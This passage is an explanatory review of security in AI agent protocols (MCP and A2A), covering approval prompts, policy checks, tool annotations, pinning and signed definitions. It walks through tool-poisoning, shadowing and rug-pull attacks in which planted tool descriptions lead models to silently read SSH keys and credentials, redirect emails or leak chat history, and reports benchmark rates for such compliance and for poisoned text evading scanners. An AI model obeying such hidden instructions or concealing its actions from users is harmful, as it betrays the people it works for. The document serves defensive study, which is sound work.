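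Yan's results are more favourable to prompts. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because they had only 18 prompts to read, and each one described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

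So prompts can work if they are rare and show what will happen. For Dana, "Allow write_file?" would have been nearly useless, but a prompt showing the two invoices side by side might have saved the bill.

MCP also lets a server pause a call and send the user to a web page, which WorkOS suggests using to confirm dangerous operations. The approval should apply only to the exact inputs Dana saw, so that the agent can't get approval for a harmless call and use it for another. WorkOS also recommends that Dana log in again first, because an agent may run for days on one login. MCP has no standard way for a server to request a fresh login. A client that responded to such a request with step-up authorization would gain more access when nobody might be watching.

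### A policy check on each call

The other approach is to have software check every call against rules written in advance. Permit.io proposes a gateway between the client and the server. Since July 2026, each MCP request over HTTP must include its method and the tool name in its headers, so the gateway can identify which tool the model called without reading the message body. The gateway then queries a policy service to determine whether to allow the call, block it or get a person's approval.

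The headers would not have helped with the overwritten invoice, because marking an invoice as paid and replacing it with another can both be calls to the same write tool with different inputs. A server can mark inputs for the client to copy into headers, but otherwise the gateway has to read the message itself to tell the calls apart.

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a checker that examines a call's inputs. It describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does to it. When Dana approves a call, she chooses how far the approval extends, such as to one file or a whole folder. ConLeash then allows later calls that stay within the approved limits on all four properties and prompts her again for any that don't. She can also write rules in ordinary language, which ConLeash turns into conditions that no approval can override.

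Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions containing 1,435 tool calls, 291 of which crossed such a limit. ConLeash caught 278 of these, Claude Code's automated check caught six, and an "Always Allow" setting caught none, because it ignores the inputs once the user has approved the tool. The comparison favours ConLeash, since they defined the limits themselves and a call that crosses one isn't necessarily harmful. They acknowledge that the automated check looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, which probably explains why it caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test but so few calls here. The overwrite that lost the invoice resembles the calls the check let through, because overwriting a file is an ordinary action.

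ConLeash uses a language model to work out the four properties, which took 4.69 seconds per call in its tests, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the rule check. Errors at this stage can also weaken a rule. In a simulation with Yan's classifier for MCP tools, a rule that banned a category of action missed 14% of the tools in that category.

Someone also has to write useful rules, and people seem reluctant to commit to them. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions through prompts, and they approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. The broad categories may partly explain this. But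 for private information, "never" would have blocked every out-of-task action without stopping any requested work, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask".

Dana would face the same difficulty. A rule against changing existing invoices would have saved the lost bill, but it would also have stopped the assistant from marking invoices as paid. She would need a rule that lets the assistant mark an invoice as paid but not replace the rest of the file, and she would probably think of it only after losing an invoice. Rules are therefore best for limits that someone can state beforehand, such as keeping the assistant out of last year's folder. Prompts are more useful for the few remaining actions that nobody can undo. A survey by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that the commercial agents often make users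 choose between burdensome approvals and opaque decisions by a model.

### When the employer decides

Suppose the furniture maker grows to 40 employees, who use a dozen MCP servers run by outside companies. Under the standard rules, each employee has to log in to each server and approve its scopes. The company can't easily see who has connected what, and an employee might connect a personal account by mistake.

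Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service staff use to log in to their work accounts. An administrator approves a server once, and employees get access based on their groups and roles. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement.

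Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the exchange behind this. Dana logs in to her assistant through the identity provider, and the assistant receives proof of her identity. When the assistant needs access to a server, it sends that proof back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG, a signed statement addressed to the server's authorization server. The identity provider checks the company's policy before issuing it. The assistant then exchanges the ID-JAG for an ordinary access token, and Dana never sees a consent page for the server.

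The identity provider can also limit the scopes, but the resource's authorization server still has to apply them. It verifies the ID-JAG, matches Dana to an account, decides what her role permits there and issues the token. Atlassian, which runs one of the participating servers, stresses that the resource's authorization server keeps control of access tokens. The method works only if the identity provider, the client and the authorization server all support it.

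The extension makes it much easier to remove access when somebody leaves, but the effect may not be as immediate as the guide describes. The identity provider takes no part in calls once the assistant has a token, so an existing token could keep working until it expires, unless the server's side cancels it too.

Without the consent page, Dana loses a chance to notice that a server is requesting write access. That seems reasonable for her employer's files, especially since people give such pages little attention. But the identity provider approves access before the assistant opens any invoices, so it can't prevent the bad overwrite either. The server still has to enforce its own limits on each call, and the host still has to determine when to ask Dana.

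## Tool descriptions that carry instructions to the model

Scopes, approval prompts and policy rules limit what Dana's assistant may do, but the model decides what to attempt partly from text that the servers supply. Suppose some suppliers bill in euros, so Dana connects a second MCP server, whose only tool converts currencies. The host adds that tool's description to the text the model reads, next to the descriptions from the file server.

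### Documentation that the model may obey

A tool description has to influence the model, because the model uses it to decide when to call the tool. Legitimate descriptions therefore contain instructions, such as to use the converter for foreign invoices, or to list a folder before reading a file in it. The second instruction makes the model call a different tool first. A dishonest developer can write an instruction of the same form that sends the model to Dana's contracts. The two instructions differ only in purpose, so a filter that removed every instruction would also break legitimate tools.

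*Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) calls tool descriptions third-party, instruction-like content. MCP doesn't require descriptions to be trustworthy, and hosts typically don't verify them.

Dana also sees less of this text than the model does. Developers write descriptions for the model, and a host with dozens of tools would fill the screen if it showed them all. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP applications. Five did not check descriptions for suspicious content before the model read them, a step called static validation. Some, including the coding agent Cline, displayed descriptions on a settings page during set-up, but users typically didn't see the full text again when a tool ran. The approval prompts in Cline and Claude Desktop contained every input, but users had to scroll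 sideways to read the long ones. Other applications run tools without asking for approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found this in the code of NextChat, a chat application.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their experiment can't really show this because all but one of the applications ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results still differed between applications running that model, so the developers of a host can do something about the problem.

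### The Invariant Labs disclosures

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security firm Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025. The notification reports two experiments with the code editor Cursor. In the first, the researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description directed the model to read private files on the user's computer, pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, and not mention this to the user. When the user asked for a sum, the model read a settings file that can hold credentials for other MCP servers and the user's SSH keys, which can give access to other computers. It then sent the contents of both to the malicious server.

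Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, which looked to her like a request to add numbers. The prompt showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view hid the stolen key. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers, says in his own account that Cursor's interface didn't show tool descriptions either.

In the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one offered the addition tool, this time with instructions for sending email in its description. Cursor's model then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. In the log, the changed address appeared only in the inputs to the email tool.

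In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025), Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a genuine server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server that offered a fact of the day. The malicious server's tool description was harmless when the user approved it, but changed the second time the server started. When the user then tried to send a WhatsApp message, the model sent it to the attacker's number and added the chat history it had read earlier in the session. The model never called the fact-of-the-day tool. Cursor showed a confirmation prompt with an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history was in the same field as the greeting, too far to the right to be visible.

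These experiments show that the attacks were possible, but Invariant Labs reported no success rates. Its April notice also listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier as susceptible, although the experiments used only Cursor. The firm was promoting its security software for agents in the same posts, so its wider claims call for some caution. Other researchers soon described similar attacks, however. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, explains how a description could make the model forward a whole conversation once the user typed a common phrase.

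Invariant Labs recommended that hosts show users the full tool descriptions and mark which parts the model reads. It also recommended pinning the version of each server and its tools, so that nobody can change them unnoticed, and putting stricter limits on the flow of data between servers. Showing the full descriptions probably helps least by itself, because few people read even approval prompts that are much shorter. Beurer-Kellner suggests that future protocols use a structured format to define what a tool can do, so that they rely less on free text.

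### What approval fails to cover

The experiments involved three forms of attack, and each one breaks a different assumption behind Dana's approval of the currency converter.

| Form | What the attacker does | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of a tool's own description | Writes a description that directs the model to misuse the converter, for example by passing it the text of private files | Dana has seen what the model will read |
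| Shadowing | Writes a description for the converter that changes how the model uses another server's tool | Approving one server affects only that server |
| Rug pull | Changes the converter's description after Dana has approved it | The tool stays as it was when she approved it |

In the first form, the log contains a call to the converter with strange inputs, so someone reading the log might find the attack. In shadowing, connecting the converter is enough. Dana may never use it, and if she doesn't, the log lists only calls to tools she trusts.

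Shadowing also gets around MCP's separation between servers. The converter has no connection to the file server, but the model reads both servers' descriptions as one text and can use the file server's tools to follow instructions in the converter's description. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the converter, which restricts what its code can reach, doesn't help because the attack depends only on the model following instructions.

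Reading a tool's original description carefully doesn't protect a user from a rug pull, in which an attacker changes the description after the user has approved the tool. A new description doesn't need a new scope, so the user won't see another consent page. The attacker can also limit the change to a short period or a few users, which makes it harder to trace afterwards.

Changes to servers are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently, meaning the entry kept its identifiers while the developer, for example, rewrote the description or replaced the remote host. The registry also had 370 servers whose remote address had moved to a different host under the same registry name, which Kraishan considers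 the closest observable sign of a rug pull.

Most of these changes are probably ordinary maintenance, since developers often rewrite descriptions and switch hosting companies. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan's figures cover only the entry for each server and can't show whether anyone altered the text of a particular tool. They do suggest that if a host alerts Dana whenever a server changes, most of the alerts will be about harmless changes, and she may start to approve them without reading.

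### How often models comply

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, the first benchmark for tool poisoning, from 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools. They used language models to help write poisoned tool descriptions for each server, then checked the descriptions by hand. In each test, the model being tested received the server's real tool list with one poisoned tool added, followed by a harmless user request. The researchers recorded which tools the model called and with what inputs.

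A test counted as a success for the attacker only if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to do the harm. The attack success rate was

successful attacks ÷ valid responses,

which leaves out responses too garbled to judge. The cases fall into three types.

| Type of case | Cases | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for what the poisoned tool offers, and the model makes a harmful call to another tool | 224 | 36.7% |
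| The user asks for something else, and the model makes a harmful call that nobody requested | 548 | 26.7% |
| The user asks for something else, and the model makes the right call with a harmful change to its inputs | 725 | 46.7% |

Wang and colleagues give the total as 1,348 cases, although the three types add up to 1,497.

The most successful type is also the hardest for a user to notice. If Dana asks the assistant to email a supplier, the prompt to send an email matches her request, and she would have to notice that the address is wrong.

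Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off, at 5.1%. Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of failures, however, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these calls as failures because they aren't stealthy, but the model was still manipulated into using a malicious tool, so the success rate understates how often descriptions misled the models.

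They also report that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%, and also raised it for the other three Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, though, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

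Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, used an automated system to write the poisoned descriptions. They tested 12 model settings once each on the 548 MCPTox cases in which the model makes a harmful call that nobody requested. As in MCPTox, the poisoned tool is never called in a successful attack, so the main advance was the automation. Success rates were more than 10 percentage points higher than with the handwritten descriptions in eight of the 12 settings. The rate rose from 59.5% to 82.9% for o1-mini, but only from 66.0% to 66.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

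The highest figure, 84.2%, was for GPT-3.5-turbo, up from 48.2% with handwritten descriptions. This result needs some caution because in MCPTox the same model complied in only 1.2% to 6.8% of cases of this type, depending on the wording. The two papers' handwritten results are close for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the other models I compare here. A difference in the set-up or the model version might explain the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo. The rise for o1-mini is therefore better evidence that automation makes the attack more effective.

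The automated descriptions were also harder to detect. In the o1-mini setting, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the handwritten poisoned tools and 1.0% of the automated ones. A second detection method flagged 77.4% and 31.4%, respectively.

Both benchmarks measure whether a model proposes the harmful call. In actual use, the host might ask the user first, or the server might reject the call. The scores are also dated, since most of the models are from 2025 or earlier. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) actually executed the tools with newer models and found rates from 0.4% to 49.7%, depending on the model.

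### Whether this is only prompt injection

Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, argues that these vulnerabilities aren't inherent to MCP, because they arise whenever a model has tools and reads text from people it shouldn't trust. The WhatsApp server would be at risk even without a malicious server, since a stranger could send the user a message containing instructions. Invariant Labs added an experiment with such a message on the day Willison's post appeared, and Cursor's model leaked the user's WhatsApp contacts. In its first notice, Invariant Labs also classifies tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection.

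A tool description arrives in a protocol field before any task begins. A dishonest supplier's invoice can affect the assistant only after the assistant opens it, but the converter's description reaches the model whenever the host loads the tool list, even if Dana only wants help with a letter.

The timing also helps the host, which knows which server sent each description and can keep a copy of the one Dana approved to compare with later versions. It can't compare invoices this way, because every invoice is new. Willison thinks hosts can prevent rug pulls by showing users the original descriptions and alerting them to any change, but he knows of no convincing general defence against prompt injection.

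Some evidence suggests that attacks in tool descriptions behave differently from attacks in tool results. Wang and colleagues took attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The success rate on Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1% with reasoning and 0.0% without it. They suggest this is because a tool's result is the newest text the model has read, while a description is one of many that have been there from the start. Invariant Labs moved an attack the other way, from a tool description to a WhatsApp message. It had to adapt the attack to make it work, and found the message version slightly harder. A host that resists one kind of attack may therefore still fail against the other, so developers need to test both.

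Willison seems right that both kinds of attack have the same cause. A separate name is still useful because the host can do things with a tool description that it can't do with an invoice.

Sources don't all define tool poisoning the same way. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes it as MCP03:2025 in its top ten for MCP, a list that is still in beta. OWASP's definition covers attackers who compromise tools, plugins or their outputs to manipulate the model, so it's wider than Invariant Labs' definition, which concerns tool descriptions. The list has separate entries for supply-chain attacks (MCP04) and prompt injection (MCP06). Instructions hidden in a tool's output could fit under either MCP03 or MCP06, so two surveys may count different attacks as tool poisoning.

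### Poisoned descriptions and malicious code

A server can also do harm without misleading the model, if its code does something the description leaves out. Han's experiments use such a tool, which is described as reading a computer's status but runs an attacker's commands.

The best-known real incident of this kind involved postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send email through the company Postmark. It was published on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and researchers described it as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Koi Security, which discovered the problem, the developer had copied Postmark's genuine code and published 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark said it had nothing to do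 with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm.

People might call this a rug pull because the developer gained users' trust before changing the code. The tool descriptions stayed the same, so a host that compared them would not have detected the change. Even a model that ignored every poisoned description would have sent the same emails. Pinning the package's version would have protected existing users until they chose to update, but they would then have needed to inspect the new code.

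OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a later case in which a WhatsApp MCP server listened for requests on the user's own computer without authentication. The flaw allowed callers to send messages and steal files, and version 0.2.1 fixed it. The Invariant Labs demonstration also involved WhatsApp, but this flaw was a developer's mistake and involved no poisoned description or malicious code.

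The number of public servers with poisoned descriptions is harder to estimate. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. That study used automated code analysis, which can mistake a forceful but honest description for an attack. When Kraishan manually checked 294 findings from a different scanner, only 56% were real, but none of the 294 were findings of tool poisoning.

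## What a tool says about its own risk

A host can't easily tell from a free-text description whether a tool deletes files or only reads them, so MCP also lets a server attach tool annotations, optional labels for a tool's behaviour that ordinary software can read. The revision of 26 March 2025 introduced them. The current message formats, in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, still define only a display title and four true-or-false labels.

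### Four labels and their defaults

| Label | Meaning when true | Default | What a client can decide with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Whether to skip the approval prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them | True | Whether to warn the user before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Whether to retry after a failure |
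| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True | Whether to check the output for untrusted content |

Only tools that can change something need destructiveHint and idempotentHint. Repeating a call that marks an invoice as paid changes nothing, but repeating one that schedules a payment may pay the supplier twice. If the connection drops during a call, an assistant can't tell whether the call went through, so it needs to know whether retrying is safe, which idempotentHint is meant to indicate.

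By default, a client should assume that a tool without labels may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the labels are optional to make servers easier to write. Many servers therefore omit them, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The meaning of openWorldHint also depends on where the server runs, since "outside" could mean beyond Dana's computer or beyond her company's network. The post recommends treating anything that counts as external for the tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

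Each label applies to every call to a tool. The write tool can replace an invoice, so the file server's developer should set its destructiveHint to true. A host that follows the label would then also warn Dana each time the assistant marked an invoice as paid.

### The dispute over untrusted labels

A dishonest developer can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. When the original proposal was under review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it can't trust, although he thought the information would be very useful if it were reliable. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

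The Model Context Protocol specification is a compromise. It defines all tool annotations as hints, which clients MUST treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust and how much weight to give their annotations. A client could be as strict as Hosmer's rule, but in practice most trust any server the user has installed. Once Dana connects the currency converter, its annotations may count for as much as those of a server her own company runs.

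The defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A client that follows them already assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool, so a label can only make it less careful. A warning from an unknown server changes nothing, and a dishonest developer would add a reassuring label. A careful client therefore loses no security by ignoring unknown servers' labels. However, it shows more prompts for harmless tools, and users seem to read prompts less carefully as they see more of them. This is probably the best argument for taking the labels into account.

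The blog post treats the title as harmless, because at worst the user sees a bad display name. Hosmer seems right to include it, since a misleading name on an approval prompt could lead Dana to approve the wrong call. Shaikh and Montaruli also list annotations among the places where an attacker can put instructions for the model.

### Hints and contracts

MCP's maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a proposed label is useful only when it is true, they argue, its proposer is asking for a contract. A contract belongs in the authorization rules, the connection between the programs, or the environment in which the tool runs. For example, if the furniture maker needs a guarantee that the converter can't send files to a stranger, it should run the converter in a sandbox that can reach only the exchange-rate service. A label can't provide this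 guarantee, and neither can the sandbox if someone else runs the converter on the internet.

The most common use of annotations fits this distinction poorly. Skipping the prompt for a read-only tool is safe only if the label is true, so by the maintainers' own test readOnlyHint looks like a request for a contract. The maintainers partly accept this, since they consider the label unusable when it comes from an untrusted server. Relying on the label is more reasonable when something else limits the damage. If the operating system gives a local file server read-only access to the folder, Dana can't lose an invoice because of a false label.

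Clients made little other use of annotations in March 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol post, none let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. The closest example was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. The maintainers found that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP has.

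### Dangerous combinations of tools

Accurate labels can still give a misleading picture, because a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally.

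Dana's file server gives the assistant access to both private data and untrusted content, because the folder holds her company's contracts and some of its files come from suppliers. If she also connects an email tool, instructions in an invoice could make the assistant send the contracts to an outsider.

This can happen even if both servers' developers are honest. The file server's developer could correctly label its reading tool as read-only. They might also set openWorldHint to false because the tool only opens files in one folder, even though outsiders wrote some of those files. A client that skips prompts for read-only tools would then let the assistant read both the contracts and the supplier's instructions without asking Dana.

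One server can also combine all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). He notes that companies usually fix such flaws in their own products by blocking the way data gets out, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources.

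Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. That would be difficult for Dana, whose assistant has to read suppliers' files and send them to an outside firm. A commenter on his newsletter suggested a less drastic rule, in which the host tracks what has happened in the session. Once the assistant has read untrusted content, the host blocks any call that could send data out, or asks the user first. For this, the host has to know which tools read private data, which bring in untrusted content and which can send data out. The four existing labels don't provide enough of this information.

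*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured what happens when a host restricts data movement between servers. In each test, an attacker controlled one of the servers.

| Data moving between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never | 8.7% | 61.8% |

In the tests, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server connected and 78.3% with five. The rates may be lower for current models, since the tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. The result for user approval is probably too favourable, because it assumes people read the prompts carefully. Even with better models, a complete ban would probably still block many legitimate jobs that need data from one server as input to another.

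### Proposals for trust and sensitivity labels

By March 2026, contributors had filed five Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) for new annotations or closely related features. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, covers trust and sensitivity and responds to gaps that both companies found running MCP in production. SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three propose one label each: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

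The GitHub user kapil8811 submitted an experimental Python library for SEP-1913 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It lets a server declare how sensitive its data is, for example whether it includes financial records or credentials. The server can also declare where a tool's inputs and outputs go and how severe the outcome of a call could be. The file server could mark its data as financial, and the email tool could declare that it sends its inputs outside the company. A host that compared these declarations could ask Dana before passing the file server's data to the email tool.

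These labels would still come from the servers, so a dishonest developer could supply false ones. They could help when honestly labeled servers are dangerous in combination.

None of the proposed labels was part of MCP at the end of 2026, since the July revision kept the original four. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, listed SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts. Under MCP's process, a draft still needs a formal review and a decision by the core maintainers. The charter set up an interest group to compare the proposals, but the group can only make recommendations.

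The group is also considering letting servers label the results of a call and letting a tool's labels vary from call to call. Both ideas would suit Dana's file server better than more labels for whole tools. A label on each result could separate the company's own contracts from invoices that strangers wrote, and labels that vary by call could distinguish marking an invoice from replacing it.

### Pinning a description

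Descriptions and annotations have the same weakness, because the server supplies both. Pinning gives the host some independent evidence. When Dana approves the converter, the host computes a hash of the tool's definition, including its name, description, inputs and annotations. On every later fetch, it checks that

SHA-256(current definition) = the hash it stored at approval.

If the values differ, the host blocks the tool until Dana has seen the change. A match proves that the definition is the one she approved, so pinning catches a rug pull in the description. A match doesn't show that the description was accurate or that the tool's code is unchanged.

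The host has to make this comparison itself. MCP has a notification for changes to a server's tool list, but sending it is only recommended (SHOULD), and a dishonest developer can leave it out. The host should also hash each tool separately. A server may list more tools once a token has more scopes, so a single hash of the whole list would raise a false alarm after a normal step-up authorization.

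### Signed definitions

A stored hash can't show who wrote a definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which adds the developer's signature:

1. The developer writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, then signs it with a private key.
2. The client checks the signature with the developer's public key, which might come with the host or from a trusted registry.
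3. If Dana hasn't approved the tool before, the client asks her to.
4. The client asks again if the developer releases a new version, or if the content has changed under the same version number.

A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's private key signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since. An impostor can copy a well-known company's tool word for word, but can't sign the copy with that company's key. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers, and 73% told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity, which gives impostors plenty of opportunity.

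Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as a defence against tool poisoning, by which they mean a malicious tool posing as a legitimate one. That meaning doesn't cover a developer who writes a poisoned description and signs it under their own name.

ETDI's protection against rug pulls is also too weak to stop the attack in its main example. In that example, a provider changes a wallpaper tool's code to upload financial documents but keeps the same definition and version number. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes its inputs and outputs, so that any change to the contract requires a new version. But the wallpaper tool could upload documents without changing the contract, just as postmark-mcp copied emails without changing its descriptions. To stop this, the host would have to enforce the tool's permissions at runtime.

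Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Developers would have to protect their keys, users would have to approve new versions, and ETDI would help little until many clients and servers supported it.

### Certificates for servers

Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, which certifies the server but does not sign individual tool descriptions. Host makers, such as Anthropic and Cursor, would issue the certificates. Commercial developers would have to prove that they control a domain, while open-source developers would have to prove that they control a package account and verify their identity. Each message would then carry a code showing that it came from the certified server.

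The certificate also lists the server's capabilities, but only in broad categories such as "tools" and "resources". It can show that the converter's developer controls a certain domain and may offer tools, but it doesn't describe what the tools do.

In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. Certificates can explain only part of the reduction. AttestMCP also marks requests from servers so that the host can tell them from the user's, and it restricts data movement between servers. The largest reductions were in the attacks that these two measures address.

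The results for attacks across servers are also hard to reconcile. AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user before data moves from one server to another. In the earlier comparison, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time under that policy. The evaluation of AttestMCP reports 8.7%, the same rate as for a complete ban on such transfers. If the evaluation did use a complete ban, the low attack rate came with a large loss of useful work.

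*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a design in which the host decides which servers to admit, how sensitive the data they handle may be, and which of their tools the agent may use. Metere's company makes Enclawed, an agent that needed to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The limit on tools is useful even if Dana doesn't know whether a server is honest, because the server can't give her assistant a new power just by adding a tool to its list.

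### Registry checks

None of these methods requires anyone to compare a description with the tool's behaviour. A registry could do this before it lists a server. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* argues that if a curated registry checks annotations against the source code, companies can use them as verified inputs to their policies. Stacklok is a vendor in this market, but the argument is sound within limits. A listing would then be evidence that a reviewer had examined one version of the code and found that the annotations matched it.

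The evidence is weaker for a remote server, because its operator can publish one version of the code and run another. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the registry checks. The public MCP registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a listing there provides no assurance about them. Automated scanners can help reviewers look for poisoned descriptions, but Shaikh and Montaruli found they are only a partial control.

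### A malicious description with a valid signature

Suppose the developer of Dana's currency converter intended from the start to steal documents. They register a domain, get a certificate for their server, and write a description that directs the model to email Dana's contracts to them. Then they label the tool read-only and sign the definition with their own key.

| Check | What it proves | Result for the converter |
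|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | The definition hasn't changed since Dana approved it | Passes |
| ETDI signature | The holder of the developer's key signed this definition | Passes |
| AttestMCP certificate | The server belongs to whoever controls the domain | Passes |
| Registry check | A reviewer examined this version and accepted it | Fails only if the reviewer notices the instructions |

A malicious developer who is truthful about their identity passes every cryptographic check. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't address malicious content from a server with valid credentials. Signatures on A2A's Agent Cards have the same limit.

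The signature and certificate would be more useful after someone discovered the theft, because they would link the description to a particular developer and the issuer could revoke the certificate. Maloyan and Namiot propose a four-hour limit on emergency revocations. But Dana's contracts would already have been stolen, and the developer could register another domain and start again.

To prevent the theft, the host needs limits that still work when a description is malicious. The furniture maker could limit the converter's input to an amount and two currency codes, so the assistant couldn't pass it a contract. That kind of limit wouldn't work for the email tool, which has to accept free text and new addresses. The host could ask Dana before the assistant emails anyone she hasn't written to before, but she would see the same prompt whether the address belonged to a new supplier or a thief.

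## What one agent can verify about another

Dana's assistant can verify even less about the accounting firm's agent than about a tool. A host can pin a tool's definition and limit what goes into it, but A2A is designed to hide a remote agent's model, tools and plans. Before sending an invoice, the assistant can check little more than the remote agent's Agent Card and the connection.

The card gives the details the assistant needs to connect, the name of the company behind the agent and the optional features the agent supports. Each skill on the card has an ID, a name, a description and tags, and often some sample requests. The A2A Protocol specification also lets an agent keep a longer card for clients that have logged in, and those clients SHOULD use it in place of the public one. The agent may show different skills to different clients, so someone who reviews the public card may not have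 seen the card that Dana's assistant acts on.

API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations with an Agent Card in August, but a standard-compliant client could read a card from only ten of them. The count probably misses agents on private company networks.

### Authentication in both directions

A2A treats agents as ordinary business applications and relies on the web security methods companies already use. The accounting agent identifies itself with a TLS certificate, which shows that the assistant has reached the firm's domain. A2A requires production systems to encrypt their connections and recommends that clients check the certificate.

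The assistant identifies itself with the kind of credential the card specifies. This might be an API key (a secret string that the firm issues), an OAuth token, a login through OpenID Connect, or mutual TLS, in which both the client and the server present certificates. The accounting agent MUST check the credential in every request's header because the A2A message itself doesn't identify the user or the client.

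The credential determines what the agent learns about the caller. An OAuth token might identify Dana, but an API key shows only that the caller has the key. If the firm issued one key for the whole furniture company, the firm's agent can't tell Dana from a colleague.

MCP specifies each step from a refused request to obtaining a token, but A2A leaves the parties to arrange credentials themselves. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, describes the resulting work in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). For every agent and every partner, somebody has to register a client with the partner's authorization server, exchange a secret and look after it. AGNTCY suggests using Client ID Metadata Documents instead, as MCP does.

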